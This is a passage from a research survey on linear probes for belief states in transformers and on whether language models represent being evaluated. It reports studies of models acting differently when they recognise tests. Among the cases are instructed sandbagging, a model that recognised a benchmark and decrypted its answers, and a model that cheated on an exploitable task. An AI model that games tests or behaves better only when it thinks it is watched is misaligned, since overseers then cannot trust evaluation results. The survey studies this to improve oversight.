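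Shai and colleagues (2026) counted dimensions, which doesn't require knowing the variables. The count gives the number of directions in use but not what they encode. Shai and colleagues say that finding such subspaces without labels will require new tools.

Researchers know which prompts came from evaluations and can label them accordingly, but these labels don't specify what a reader should believe after a given history. If a probe gives a 60 percent probability of evaluation for a prompt that did come from one, researchers can't tell from the label alone whether the probe has missed something or whether the text supports exactly 60 percent.

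## Does a successful probe show that the model uses the belief?

When a probe recovers the correct belief from a network's activations, the result directly supports only the claim that a linear map can compute the belief from those activations (readout). It does not by itself show that training put the belief there (learning) or that the network's output depends on it (use). Experiments have found cases where some of these three hold and others don't.

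### When a linear probe finds nothing

A probe can fail to recover the belief even from a network that predicts perfectly. Goldstein built such a transformer by hand for Random-Random-XOR, and Shai and colleagues cite it.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a vector stores the two random bits as separate numbers, u and v. The third bit is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A linear readout has the form au + bv + c. Its values for the pairs 00 and 11 add up to a + b + 2c, and so do its values for 01 and 10. But the right answers add up to 0 for 00 and 11 and to 2 for 01 and 10, so no choice of a, b and c gets all four pairs right. The best linear guess is 1/2 for every pair, which is no better than chance, although the vector contains everything needed to predict the third bit. One nonlinear step, such as taking the absolute value of u − v, gives the answer.

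A transformer must represent its next-token forecast in linear form by its last step, which applies a linear map and rescales the result into probabilities. Distinctions that matter only to later tokens don't have to be in linear form, so a linear probe's failure to find one is weak evidence that the information is missing.

Trained transformers seem to develop the linear code. A 2025 hackathon report, *Constrained belief updates and geometric structures*, found it in another transformer trained on Random-Random-XOR, again only after joining the vectors from all layers. The best possible loss was 89 percent of that transformer's loss.

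It is unclear how such a transformer computes the beliefs. The additive scheme that Piotrowski and colleagues found on Mess3 can't explain it. A single bit of this process, taken alone, is evidence about the hidden state only at its own position. Earlier bits are informative about the current state only in combination with other bits, so the scheme has nothing to add from earlier tokens.

### Did training put the belief there?

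An untrained network with random weights is a natural baseline. If a probe recovers the belief equally well from that network, the probe's success on the trained network doesn't show that training contributed anything.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) made this comparison with small transformers trained on three versions of a hidden Markov model with four states and six tokens. The versions had the same transition probabilities but differed in how much the tokens revealed about the hidden state. In the easy version, the first state emitted its most common token 78 percent of the time. In the hard version, no token had a probability above 25 percent in any state. X trained five transformers on each version and stopped training each one when its loss came within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible.

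| How visible the state is | R², trained network | Error, trained network | Error, untrained network | Error, last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The errors are Kullback-Leibler divergences between the correct belief and the probe's estimate. They are comparable only within a row, because in the hard version the correct belief barely changes, so even a poor probe has a small error. Within each row, a probe does about as well on the untrained network as on the trained one. A probe that reads the last four raw tokens, with no network, does as well or better.

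The high R² values are therefore no evidence of learning. An untrained transformer still gives each token its own random vector, and its attention mixes in the vectors of earlier tokens. When a few recent tokens nearly determine the belief, a probe can recover it from that mixture alone.

In the hard version, the transformers may not have learned to use the history at all. X's matrices imply that knowing the previous hidden state would improve predictions by only about 0.006 nats per token over always forecasting the tokens' overall frequencies, compared with about 0.18 nats in the easy version. That constant forecast would therefore have met the 0.02-nat standard. It would also have predicted better than the trained transformers, whose excess loss averaged 0.019 nats.

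X did find one sign of learning. X sorted the activations into four groups, matched each group to a hidden state, and compared how often the activations moved between groups with the true transition probabilities. In the medium version, the average error was 0.221 for trained networks, 0.271 for untrained ones, and 0.355 with shuffled labels. Training reduced the error in all five pairs. In the easy version, trained and untrained networks again did about equally well, and in the hard version neither beat random labels.

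Shai and colleagues saw the probe's error fall during training on Mess3. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) studied that fall in detail by training sixteen transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as in the original experiment. The excess loss and the probe's error both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws, and the fractal in the probe's output became sharper.

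The two sets of results are compatible if random weights already permit a rough readout and long training makes it precise. X's transformers trained on 1,200 sequences, at most 30 times each, and their training stopped at a fairly loose standard. Farrugia-Roberts's transformers each trained on 640 million fresh sequences. Neither Mess3 experiment compared its probe with one that reads recent tokens directly, so it is unclear how much of the readout requires a network.

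Longer training doesn't always improve the match. Farrugia-Roberts trained one transformer for 100 million steps, and its probe error reached a minimum, rose again and then began to level off. A transformer of limited size can't compute the exact belief, so training may be moving its activations toward a slightly different set, passing closest to the correct belief on the way. Farrugia-Roberts devised this explanation after seeing the rise and used it to predict the levelling off, but a fitted version didn't match the numbers.

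A falling probe error only correlates with better prediction. The attention pattern that Piotrowski and colleagues found on Mess3 is stronger evidence of learning, because random weights would match the predicted rate of decay only by chance. Random-Random-XOR also provides some evidence, because a linear combination of raw tokens can't give its third bit. Shai and colleagues found that the probe's error fell as the transformer's loss improved on this process too.

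### Does the output depend on it?

Testing whether the model uses the belief requires an intervention. X copied the activation vector from one run of a network into another and measured how much the forecast changed. In the easy version, the forecast changed by an average of 0.236 nats when the two vectors came from different groups (and so, roughly, from different hidden states) and 0.009 nats when they came from the same group. The averages were 0.080 and 0.007 in the medium version, and 0.0030 and 0.0010 in the hard version.

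The swaps have a causal effect, which shrinks as the hidden state becomes harder to observe. When all the states emit nearly the same mix of tokens, even a perfect predictor should barely change its forecast if its belief changes, so the smaller effect doesn't mean that the networks depend less on the belief.

In another test, X replaced the vector with the average vector of a chosen group and compared the forecast with the token probabilities of the matching hidden state. In the easy version, the mismatch fell from 0.785 to 0.323 nats with the right group's average and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. In the hard version, the right and wrong averages gave nearly the same mismatch, 0.0223 and 0.0228 nats, so the network's forecast barely depended on which group's average X used.

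These interventions replace the whole vector, not only the belief. X also appears to have made them at the output of the last layer, from which the network computes its forecast directly, so a swap there necessarily transfers the other run's forecast. Such a swap shows that the groups sort histories by what the network predicts, but not that the prediction depends on a separate belief.

A more specific test changes the belief and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran this test in *Pretty Linear Liars*, on the original Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues. They fitted probes on every sequence of up to eight tokens, using activations from the final LayerNorm, the last rescaling before the network computes its forecast. They then made the smallest change to the activations that moved a probe's output from the current belief to a chosen one. If the network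 uses the information the probe decodes, its forecast should change to the one the chosen belief implies.

| How they chose the directions | Readout error | Forecast error after steering | Variance of activations along the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 |
| Trained directly to steer | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 |

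The least-squares probe, the kind that Shai and colleagues used, recovered the belief almost exactly, but steering with it barely affected the forecast. A ridge probe minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ on the squared weights. Its readout error was about 40 times larger than the least-squares probe's, but its error after steering was about 110 times smaller.

The reason lies in how least squares treats directions in which the activations hardly vary. Take the principal directions of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another. With n inputs, the weight that a probe gives to one of them is

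w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ = 0 for least squares. If the variance is tiny, even a trace of covariance produces a large weight.

Suppose the network computes its forecast from a direction with variance 10 and a covariance of 1 with the belief. Least squares gives that direction a weight of 0.1. Another direction, which the network ignores, has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001 with the belief. Its correlation with the belief may be as low as 0.025, yet its weight is 10, a hundred times that of the direction the network uses.

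The smallest change that raises this probe's output by 0.5 moves the activations by 0.05 along the quiet direction and only 0.0005 along the direction the network uses. The probe's output changes as intended, but the network's forecast doesn't. With λ/n = 0.01, the probe's weights become about 0.001 on the quiet direction and 0.1 on the one the network uses, so the smallest change that raises the output by 0.5 now moves the activations by about 5 along the direction the network uses.

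In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5 percent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Variation that small is below single-precision rounding error for numbers near 1, so it may not reflect anything the network computes.

Checking a probe on held-out inputs doesn't reliably expose the problem, because a faint regularity can hold across all the data without the network using it. When Emneby and colleagues fitted both probes on 80 percent of the sequences, the least-squares probe still had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on the other 20 percent, and steering with it still had no effect.

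This result corrects the method behind the original Mess3 finding, because the directions that give the most accurate readout of the belief are not the ones the network uses. It also supports the claim that the network uses the belief. The ridge probe was fitted only to read the belief, then chosen from a set of such probes for how well its plane steered the forecast. That plane lay within 29 degrees of the one found by training on steering alone, while the least-squares plane was almost perpendicular to the steering-trained plane. Moving the activations within the ridge plane changed the forecast much as Bayes' rule requires.

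However, this demonstrates only a narrow kind of use. On Mess3, the correct forecast is a rescaled copy of the belief, and the steps after the final LayerNorm only compute the forecast, so every network that predicts Mess3 well must have directions there that control its forecast. The experiment doesn't test whether the network uses the belief at one token to work out the belief at the next. Shai and colleagues had pointed out that they hadn't tested whether the network carries out Bayesian updates. On Random-Random-XOR, one could try steering an earlier layer between two beliefs that share a next-token forecast, and check whether later forecasts change.

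Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model Llama-2-7B, using people's birth years. They copied the component along the probe's direction from the activation for one person's name into the activation for another's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the first person's. Copying along the least-squares direction left the error at 13.7, the same as doing nothing. The ridge direction reduced it to 7.1, and the direction trained to steer reduced it to 6.4, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

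This time, held-out data did reveal a problem. The least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new names, while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. The ridge probe largely ignored a direction that varied about 6,700 times as much as the one it chose, so it did not succeed just by choosing the direction with the most variance. The analysis covers probes for continuous quantities. Emneby and colleagues leave probes for yes-or-no labels, which usually rely on logistic regression, for later work.

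### What pretrained models do with the belief

Dai and colleagues tested use in pretrained language models that had to infer a hidden Markov model from the prompt. They took pairs of histories in which the most probable hidden state differed, ran Qwen-3-1.7B on one history, and patched in information from the other at a single layer and position. The patches were of three kinds, from the broadest to the most specific:

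- the whole activation vector
- only its component in the eight directions where activations varied most
- only the smallest change that made a probe read the other history's belief

They compared two regimes. In one, the hidden state changes slowly and the tokens are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from many tokens. In the other, the latest token nearly identifies the state.

At suitable layers, all three patches moved the model's forecast towards its forecast for the other history in both regimes. Even the most specific patch worked, so the forecast depends on the directions the probe reads. But in the slow, noisy regime, the probe could already read the belief at the three lowest layers, where no patch had the intended effect, not even the one that replaced the whole vector.

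A whole-vector patch can fail because it changes only one position, and the transformer's layers above the patch can still use evidence from all the earlier positions. These later layers seem to bypass the belief that is readable at the bottom of the network.

Another model, OLMo-2-1B, is a clearer case of a belief that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. The probe recovered the belief with a high R², but patching failed even when Dai and colleagues replaced the whole vector. This model also predicted the sequences less well.

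Patching can also distinguish between quantities that are equally easy to recover with a probe. In both regimes, a probe could recover the forecast based only on the latest token. When the latest token identified the state, patching that forecast worked almost as well as patching the belief, as expected. In the slow, noisy regime, patching the forecast had essentially no effect.

Among the approximate methods that Dai and colleagues compared, a weighted combination of a few recent tokens produced the patches that worked best across both regimes. That supports their conclusion that the models don't carry out the ideal Bayesian update. A successful belief patch can't show by itself whether a model uses the ideal belief or a good approximation to it, because the two often agree, and patching towards one is then nearly the same as patching towards the other.

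The two descriptions also overlap. The additive scheme from Mess3 is a weighted combination of tokens, so a network can work this way and still represent an approximate belief.

### Searching for beliefs in ordinary text

For ordinary text, there is no known belief to fit a probe to, so *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looks for the shape that beliefs should have. A model that tracks a belief over three hidden states might have a group of features whose combined activity fills a triangle.

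Levinson took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B, grouped those that pointed in similar directions, and fitted triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents to each group. Thirteen groups looked promising enough to pass screening. As a control, Levinson screened random groups of the same features in the same way, and three passed.

The method had partly worked on a small transformer trained on five known generators. It found a separate cluster for each generator without labels, but its coordinates recovered the true beliefs with an R² of 0.31 to 0.89.

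A cluster can fill a triangle without representing a belief, for example if each feature responds to its own kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a text's position in the triangle predicted Gemma's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. Levinson ran this test separately on texts near the corners and in the interior. Three real clusters passed near the corners and four in the interior. Two passed both tests, so five of the 13 passed at least one.

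The caption above these results says that one null cluster passed in the interior, but the figures below it show none, and the text states that no null cluster passed either test.

Even so, the contrast between zero out of three and five out of 13 is weak. If passing had nothing to do with whether a cluster was real, all five passes would still fall among the real clusters 29 percent of the time. The test was also harder for the null clusters to pass. They had 17, 47 and 51 features, while the real ones had between 4 and 26, and the best of 51 single features is harder to beat than the best of six.

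A cluster could also pass without representing a belief. A position in a triangle takes two numbers to specify and a single feature provides only one, so several unrelated features could pass in combination. Levinson raises this possibility for the cluster with the most consistent results.

To test whether the model uses the belief, Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. Only eight real clusters had descriptions that the judge could apply reliably enough for this test. The highest score was 0.419, from a cluster that had also passed the predictive test near the corners. The best null cluster scored 0.358, higher than the other seven real clusters.

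Levinson stresses that this was the only cluster where prediction and steering agreed, but it was also the only one of the five clusters passing the predictive test that was among the eight Levinson steered, so they could not have agreed on any other. The scores are hard to interpret because the text describes them as averages over three kinds of edit and three strengths, while the table lists a best kind and strength for each cluster. Each score may therefore be the best of nine attempts.

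The corners of this cluster seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person writing. The judge recognised the second-person corner only 7 percent of the time, although most of the texts found near a corner were near that one. Steering worked mainly between the first-person and third-person corners.

In the interior of the triangle, position predicted nothing about the next token, while the best single feature predicted a little. A model that tracked a belief would be unsure there which kind of text it was reading, so this result is evidence against a graded belief. The cluster could equally consist of a few features that respond to grammatical person.

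Levinson presents the findings as preliminary and argues that confirming any of these clusters would require texts whose correct position in the triangle is known.

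## What do language models represent about being evaluated?

Most evidence about evaluation awareness comes from ordinary prompts, where nobody knows what the model should believe about whether it is being evaluated. Researchers label each prompt as evaluation or real use according to its source. They then fit probes to the model's activations, search its writing for remarks about being evaluated, or check whether its behaviour changes. These measures often disagree, so a claim that a model is "aware" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it is based on.

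### Probes on a 70-billion-parameter model

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, fitted linear probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their most useful training set contains yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Each question appears twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The probe is the difference between the average activations at the two answers. To score a new prompt, they project the activation at every token onto this direction and average the results.

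They made one such probe for each of the model's 80 layers, repeated this with five other training sets, and kept the best layer for each set. They chose these layers using 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled as evaluation and half as deployment. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

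The six chosen probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829. The top one was trained on SAD itself, so the yes-or-no probe, which scored 0.816 at layer 23, is a better guide to how far the method generalises. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517. Rules based on prompt length and on special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layers using the same 400 prompts on which they report scores, so the probes' scores are probably somewhat too high.

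The yes-or-no probe also transferred best to other datasets, including benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and real user requests from the WildChat conversation dataset. However, it mislabelled as evaluations some real users' maths questions that looked like benchmark problems. The other five probes were less consistent across datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied this probe to four sets of prompts used to evaluate deception. It labelled 37 percent of the prompts in one set as evaluations, and 81, 94 and 100 percent in the others. The researchers suspect that such evaluations look artificial to models. But they observed that the prompts labelled as evaluations contained more structured or formatted text, so the probe may have responded to layout.

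### Does the signal grow with size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the distance between the best layer's AUROC and 0.5 grows with model size, following a power law.

This trend rests on few model sizes per family, with two for Llama 3.1 and one for GPT-OSS. Chaudhary and colleagues also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing reports that they had been trained on benchmark data. Qwen's scores didn't rise with size, so this excluded the family that fitted the trend worst. The researchers scored probes by their distance from 0.5, so a probe that ranked the prompts backwards counted as a success.

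*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same SAD prompts and the same kind of yes-or-no pairs on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from evaluation or deployment.

| Model and size | Best AUROC | Depth of the best layer (1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
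|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
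| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

Neither Qwen's nor Gemma's scores rise smoothly with model size, and Gemma's fall. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. Qwen's drop from 0.792 to 0.690 is therefore probably real, while the difference between its two largest models could be noise. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the SAD prompts and found none, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

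In both families, the best layer is near the end of the network in most of the smaller models but earlier in the largest. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available sooner. The Qwen 14B result suggests a simpler explanation, because the best layer, at a depth of 0.021, is the first of 48, and Manek reads each layer at its input. If the layers are counted as described, the activations there are only token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for individual tokens before it combines any of them.

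The embedding at the answer position is then just that of the letter A or B. The probe's direction can only be the difference between the two letters' embeddings, which is unrelated to evaluation, yet it separates the prompts with an AUROC of 0.754. Averaging projections onto this direction over a whole prompt sorts prompts by their vocabulary. An AUROC in this range is therefore weak evidence that a model represents evaluation at all.

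Nayan and colleagues probed 35 open models and also got their highest score, 0.86, on the 1B version of Llama 3.2. That is higher than the score on the same SAD prompts for the 70B model in which Nguyen and colleagues first found the signal. The best layer in the 1B model was the sixth of 16, the same depth as Manek's. Across all 35 models, the median depth of the best layer was 0.46 of the way through the model.

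Model size mattered a little more when Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify 500 conversation transcripts. Of 37 models, 24 did better than chance. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the AUROC, and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Letting a model reason before it answered made no reliable difference. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

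### Format, topic or evaluation?

Nearly all these studies take their evaluation prompts from one set of collections and their deployment prompts from another. The two sets differ in layout, subject, length and tone, so a probe or a model can use any of these differences to tell the prompts apart, even if the model doesn't represent whether it is being evaluated.

Devbunova varied format and setting separately and found, as described earlier, that a probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages responded to format rather than setting. The probe missed every evaluation prompt in conversational form. Differences in length can't explain the result, because Devbunova had matched the two training collections for length. Academic tone can't explain it either, because the probe labeled almost none of the chat messages as evaluations when they were rewritten in an academic tone with their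 structure unchanged. The pattern was the same at every layer reported, from the 8th to the 31st.

Neither this probe nor Devbunova's second one, which was trained on both settings in both formats, labelled any of 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as an evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues' probe labelled most prompts in three of their four deception sets as evaluations. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the contrast shows how much the label "evaluation" depends on a probe's training data.

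Nayan and colleagues asked 32 models to classify Devbunova's prompts as evaluations or not. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models labelled almost everything in benchmark format as an evaluation, so their earlier success had come largely from recognising the format.

Rewriting the prompts seemed to affect Gemma's activations less than its answers. In the experiment by Nayan and colleagues mentioned earlier, Gemma's accuracy on SAD prompts fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but a probe fitted to the original prompts still scored at least 0.98 on paraphrases of prompts it had not seen. However, a paraphrase keeps the subject of the request. If SAD's evaluation prompts cover different topics from its deployment prompts, the probe could rely on topic for both the originals and the paraphrases. The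 score is also much higher than 0.86 because this probe was fitted to SAD's own labels, whereas the earlier probes were fitted to separate pairs and then tested on SAD.

Matched training pairs reduce the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task in the same style, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator, so differences between collections can't have shaped the direction. At the best layer, it separated WildChat requests from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Random directions did worse.

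The final comparison still used unmatched collections, so a direction that represents formality as well as evaluators would separate them too. The results also varied a lot by layer. In the Olmo models, several layers scored below chance, meaning the benchmark prompts looked more like talk with a real user. In Nemotron 49B, the score was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards.

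The cleanest comparison would use prompts that differ in one known cue and are otherwise identical, both when researchers build a probe and when they score it. The prompts must differ somewhere, because identical histories leave a model in the same state.

### What models say about it

Heidari and colleagues also collected 3,000 replies from each of the six models to prompts from the MASK evaluation. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 3 for awareness of being evaluated, where 1 means weak or ambiguous signs and 2 means an explicit statement. Across the models, between 93.9 and 99.8 percent of replies scored 0, and at most 0.2 percent scored 2 or more. The models rarely said they were being evaluated, even though a probe could separate evaluation prompts from real use.

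The replies that scored above 0 did not clearly come from the prompts the probe rated most evaluation-like. The rank correlation between reply scores and probe ratings stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the probe did no better than random directions.

The correlations are weak partly because the remarks are rare. If 5 percent of replies score above 0, even a probe that ranked all of them at the top would reach a correlation of only about 0.38. For the model with the fewest such replies, 0.17 percent, the maximum is about 0.07. The measured correlations therefore show that the probe doesn't predict these few remarks well, but they can't show that what the models say is unrelated to what they represent.

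Olmo's developers released versions of the model from several points in training, so Heidari and colleagues could follow both measures over time. The base model, trained only to predict text, already separated the two kinds of prompt. The separation became sharper after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, and changed little afterwards. The probe's direction also settled at that stage. The settled direction had a cosine similarity to the base model's direction of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, while the directions from all later stages were nearly identical (similarities of at least 0.998).

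The model's written replies only partly followed this pattern. In the 32B model, the share of replies with any sign of awareness of being evaluated rose from 0.9 percent in the base model to 3.4 percent after fine-tuning and 6.1 percent in the final reasoning version. But the whole increase was in weak signs. The share of replies with stronger signs, scored 2 or 3, fell from 0.53 to 0.13 percent.

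### What changes behaviour

Researchers have tried to change a model's behavior by steering it along a probe's direction. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering along their probes recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25 percent, but one that recovered about 22 percent represented Japanese emoticons. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was deployed recovered 83 percent.

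Nayan and colleagues got a similarly weak result from steering at one layer, which changed the AUROC of the models' own classifications by at most 0.017. Steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once had clear effects. The AUROC of its transcript classifications fell by up to 0.123. Steering towards "evaluation" made it label every deployment prompt in SAD as an evaluation and made harmful requests succeed more often, while steering towards "deployment" made it safer. The success rate of harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 of 200 requests. Random vectors of the same kind had none of these effects, so the direction does influence the model's behaviour.

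It is less clear that it controls a belief about evaluation. In a separate experiment on 35 models, Nayan and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests saying that a grader would assess the reply. Average compliance fell from 18.0 to 13.2 percent, whereas steering Llama towards "evaluation" had raised it. A sentence saying that the situation was real also lowered compliance, to 12.2 percent. If the models were responding to whether they were being evaluated, the two sentences should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both just made the request sound more serious.

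Over 2,587 matched pairs, one 8B reasoning model refused outright 10.7 percent of the time when the request was framed as hypothetical and 16.5 percent when it was presented as real. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous replies, so the share of requests it complied with hardly changed. Framing a request as hypothetical is also different from presenting it as an evaluation.

Heidari and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-8B towards "AI evaluator" also raised the average awareness score of its replies, by about 1.5 points out of 3. The larger Olmo model's score rose by only 0.2. A direction that only made the word "evaluator" more likely could also raise the score, so the result doesn't establish that the models came to expect an evaluation.

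Nayan and colleagues compared six such measures across their models and found that only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated, so a model's rank on one measure does little to predict its rank on another. Models that were better at classifying transcripts changed their compliance less when the framing of a request changed (a correlation of −0.79). How well a model classified transcripts was almost unrelated to the strength of its probe signal (−0.11).

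Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles less successfully in safety evaluations than in comparable production work. This runs against the concern that models behave well only when watched. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation. This fits their finding that the stated objective changes behaviour more than the fact of being evaluated, although the evaluation tasks may also have been harder.

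### What the laboratories measure

Developers publish system cards, which are safety and capability reports, with their new models. Recent cards and the outside evaluations done for them contain several figures on evaluation awareness, and these figures count different things:

| Model | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts where internal readouts link the recognition of a test to a concrete choice | 43% |
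| Claude Mythos Preview | Audit transcripts where the model privately considers whether it is being tested | about 29% |
| GPT-5.5 (a version from before release) | Samples where the model states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 16% |

The Mythos 5.2 figure comes from its system card, which cheema quotes. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. The 43 percent is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more. The share was lower for earlier Anthropic models, at 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

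cheema objects that the card says little about how far this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The scale as quoted gives the same score whether the model acted better or worse as a result. It also depends on a judge's reading of internal evidence, not on an intervention that removes the recognition and observes what changes. And all the transcripts came from audits, so the model was right to treat them as tests. Judging how well it distinguishes the settings would also require the share of real conversations that get the same score.

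In the experiment by peralice described earlier, one line about a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat much less often, which gives some indication of the effect size. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. peralice also found almost no cheating in most of a set of tasks built to tempt models, but the model did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. That is a single task, but it suggests that low cheating rates on tasks built to tempt models may not carry over to other work.

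The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Overview*, an outside summary of that model's system card. The news site Forkast reported the measurements for the GPT models, which were made by the evaluator Apollo Research. A fall in stated awareness from 43 to 16 percent could mean that the newer model recognises fewer evaluations or that it mentions them less often. Heidari and colleagues' results give little reason to prefer the first explanation. Anthropic, by contrast, reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that stated awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models.

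Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that several Chinese models also recognised safety evaluations and adjusted their responses, as reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on the laboratory's measure of evaluation awareness.

In some cases the effect on behaviour is clear without statistics. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a benchmark in which models search the web for obscure facts. In some runs, the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's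 alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Separation without a belief to compare it with

From the theory of causal states, we would expect base models to separate MASK prompts from WildChat requests even if the models had no notion of evaluation. The two collections differ in subject and style, and different text tends to follow them. Keeping many of these differences helps a model predict text, and a probe can find a direction among them that separates the collections. The sharper separation after fine-tuning can also be explained without a notion of evaluation, because information about who is asking and what kind of reply they want is more useful to a model that has learned to reply to users.

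None of these studies computes the correct probability of evaluation for any prompt. AUROC doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities are correct, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model that assigned a probability of 0.2 percent to every evaluation prompt and 0.1 percent to every deployment prompt would get a perfect AUROC, even though it put the probability of evaluation near zero for every prompt.

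A model can also have a low AUROC when its belief is correct. Suppose a single cue appears in 60 percent of evaluation prompts and 20 percent of deployment prompts, and the prompts are otherwise alike. The best possible reader would then score 0.70, about the threshold that Heidari and colleagues use. Without that reader's correct probabilities for comparison, we can't tell whether a model that scores 0.70 has used all the evidence in the text or missed most of it.

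## How can a required distinction be audited?

An auditor can check whether a model distinguishes two particular histories, and whether a stated standard requires it to, even without a correct probability of evaluation for comparison. There is no established procedure for such an audit. The one below combines methods that researchers have published separately.

1. Name the standard that creates the requirement: the training data, a task, or the model's own behaviour.
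2. Choose pairs of histories that differ in the fact of interest and in little else.
3. Add the same follow-up text to both histories, sample many continuations and compare them.
4. Look for the information in the activations with a regularised probe, and compare the result with an untrained network and with the raw text.
5. Change the activations and compare the effect with a prediction made beforehand.

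### Comparing continuations when the rules are known

The closest existing method compares continuations in worlds with known rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies text that follows a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states in which each token either leads to exactly one next state or is illegal. In the paper's main example, the tokens are the turns of a taxi ride through Manhattan, and the state is the taxi's current intersection and destination.

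Two routes that reach the same state have the same legal continuations. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, any two states of the smallest such machine differ in at least one legal continuation. These states are therefore like causal states, except that they depend on which continuations are legal rather than on how probable each one is.

The distinguishing continuation may be long, so checking single tokens isn't enough. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the state of the board, but if each column can hold 1,000 disks, its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions.

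Their two metrics therefore use longer continuations. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

- **Compression** uses two routes to the same state. They sample 30 continuations from the model after one route and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if all 30 pass and 0 if any fails.
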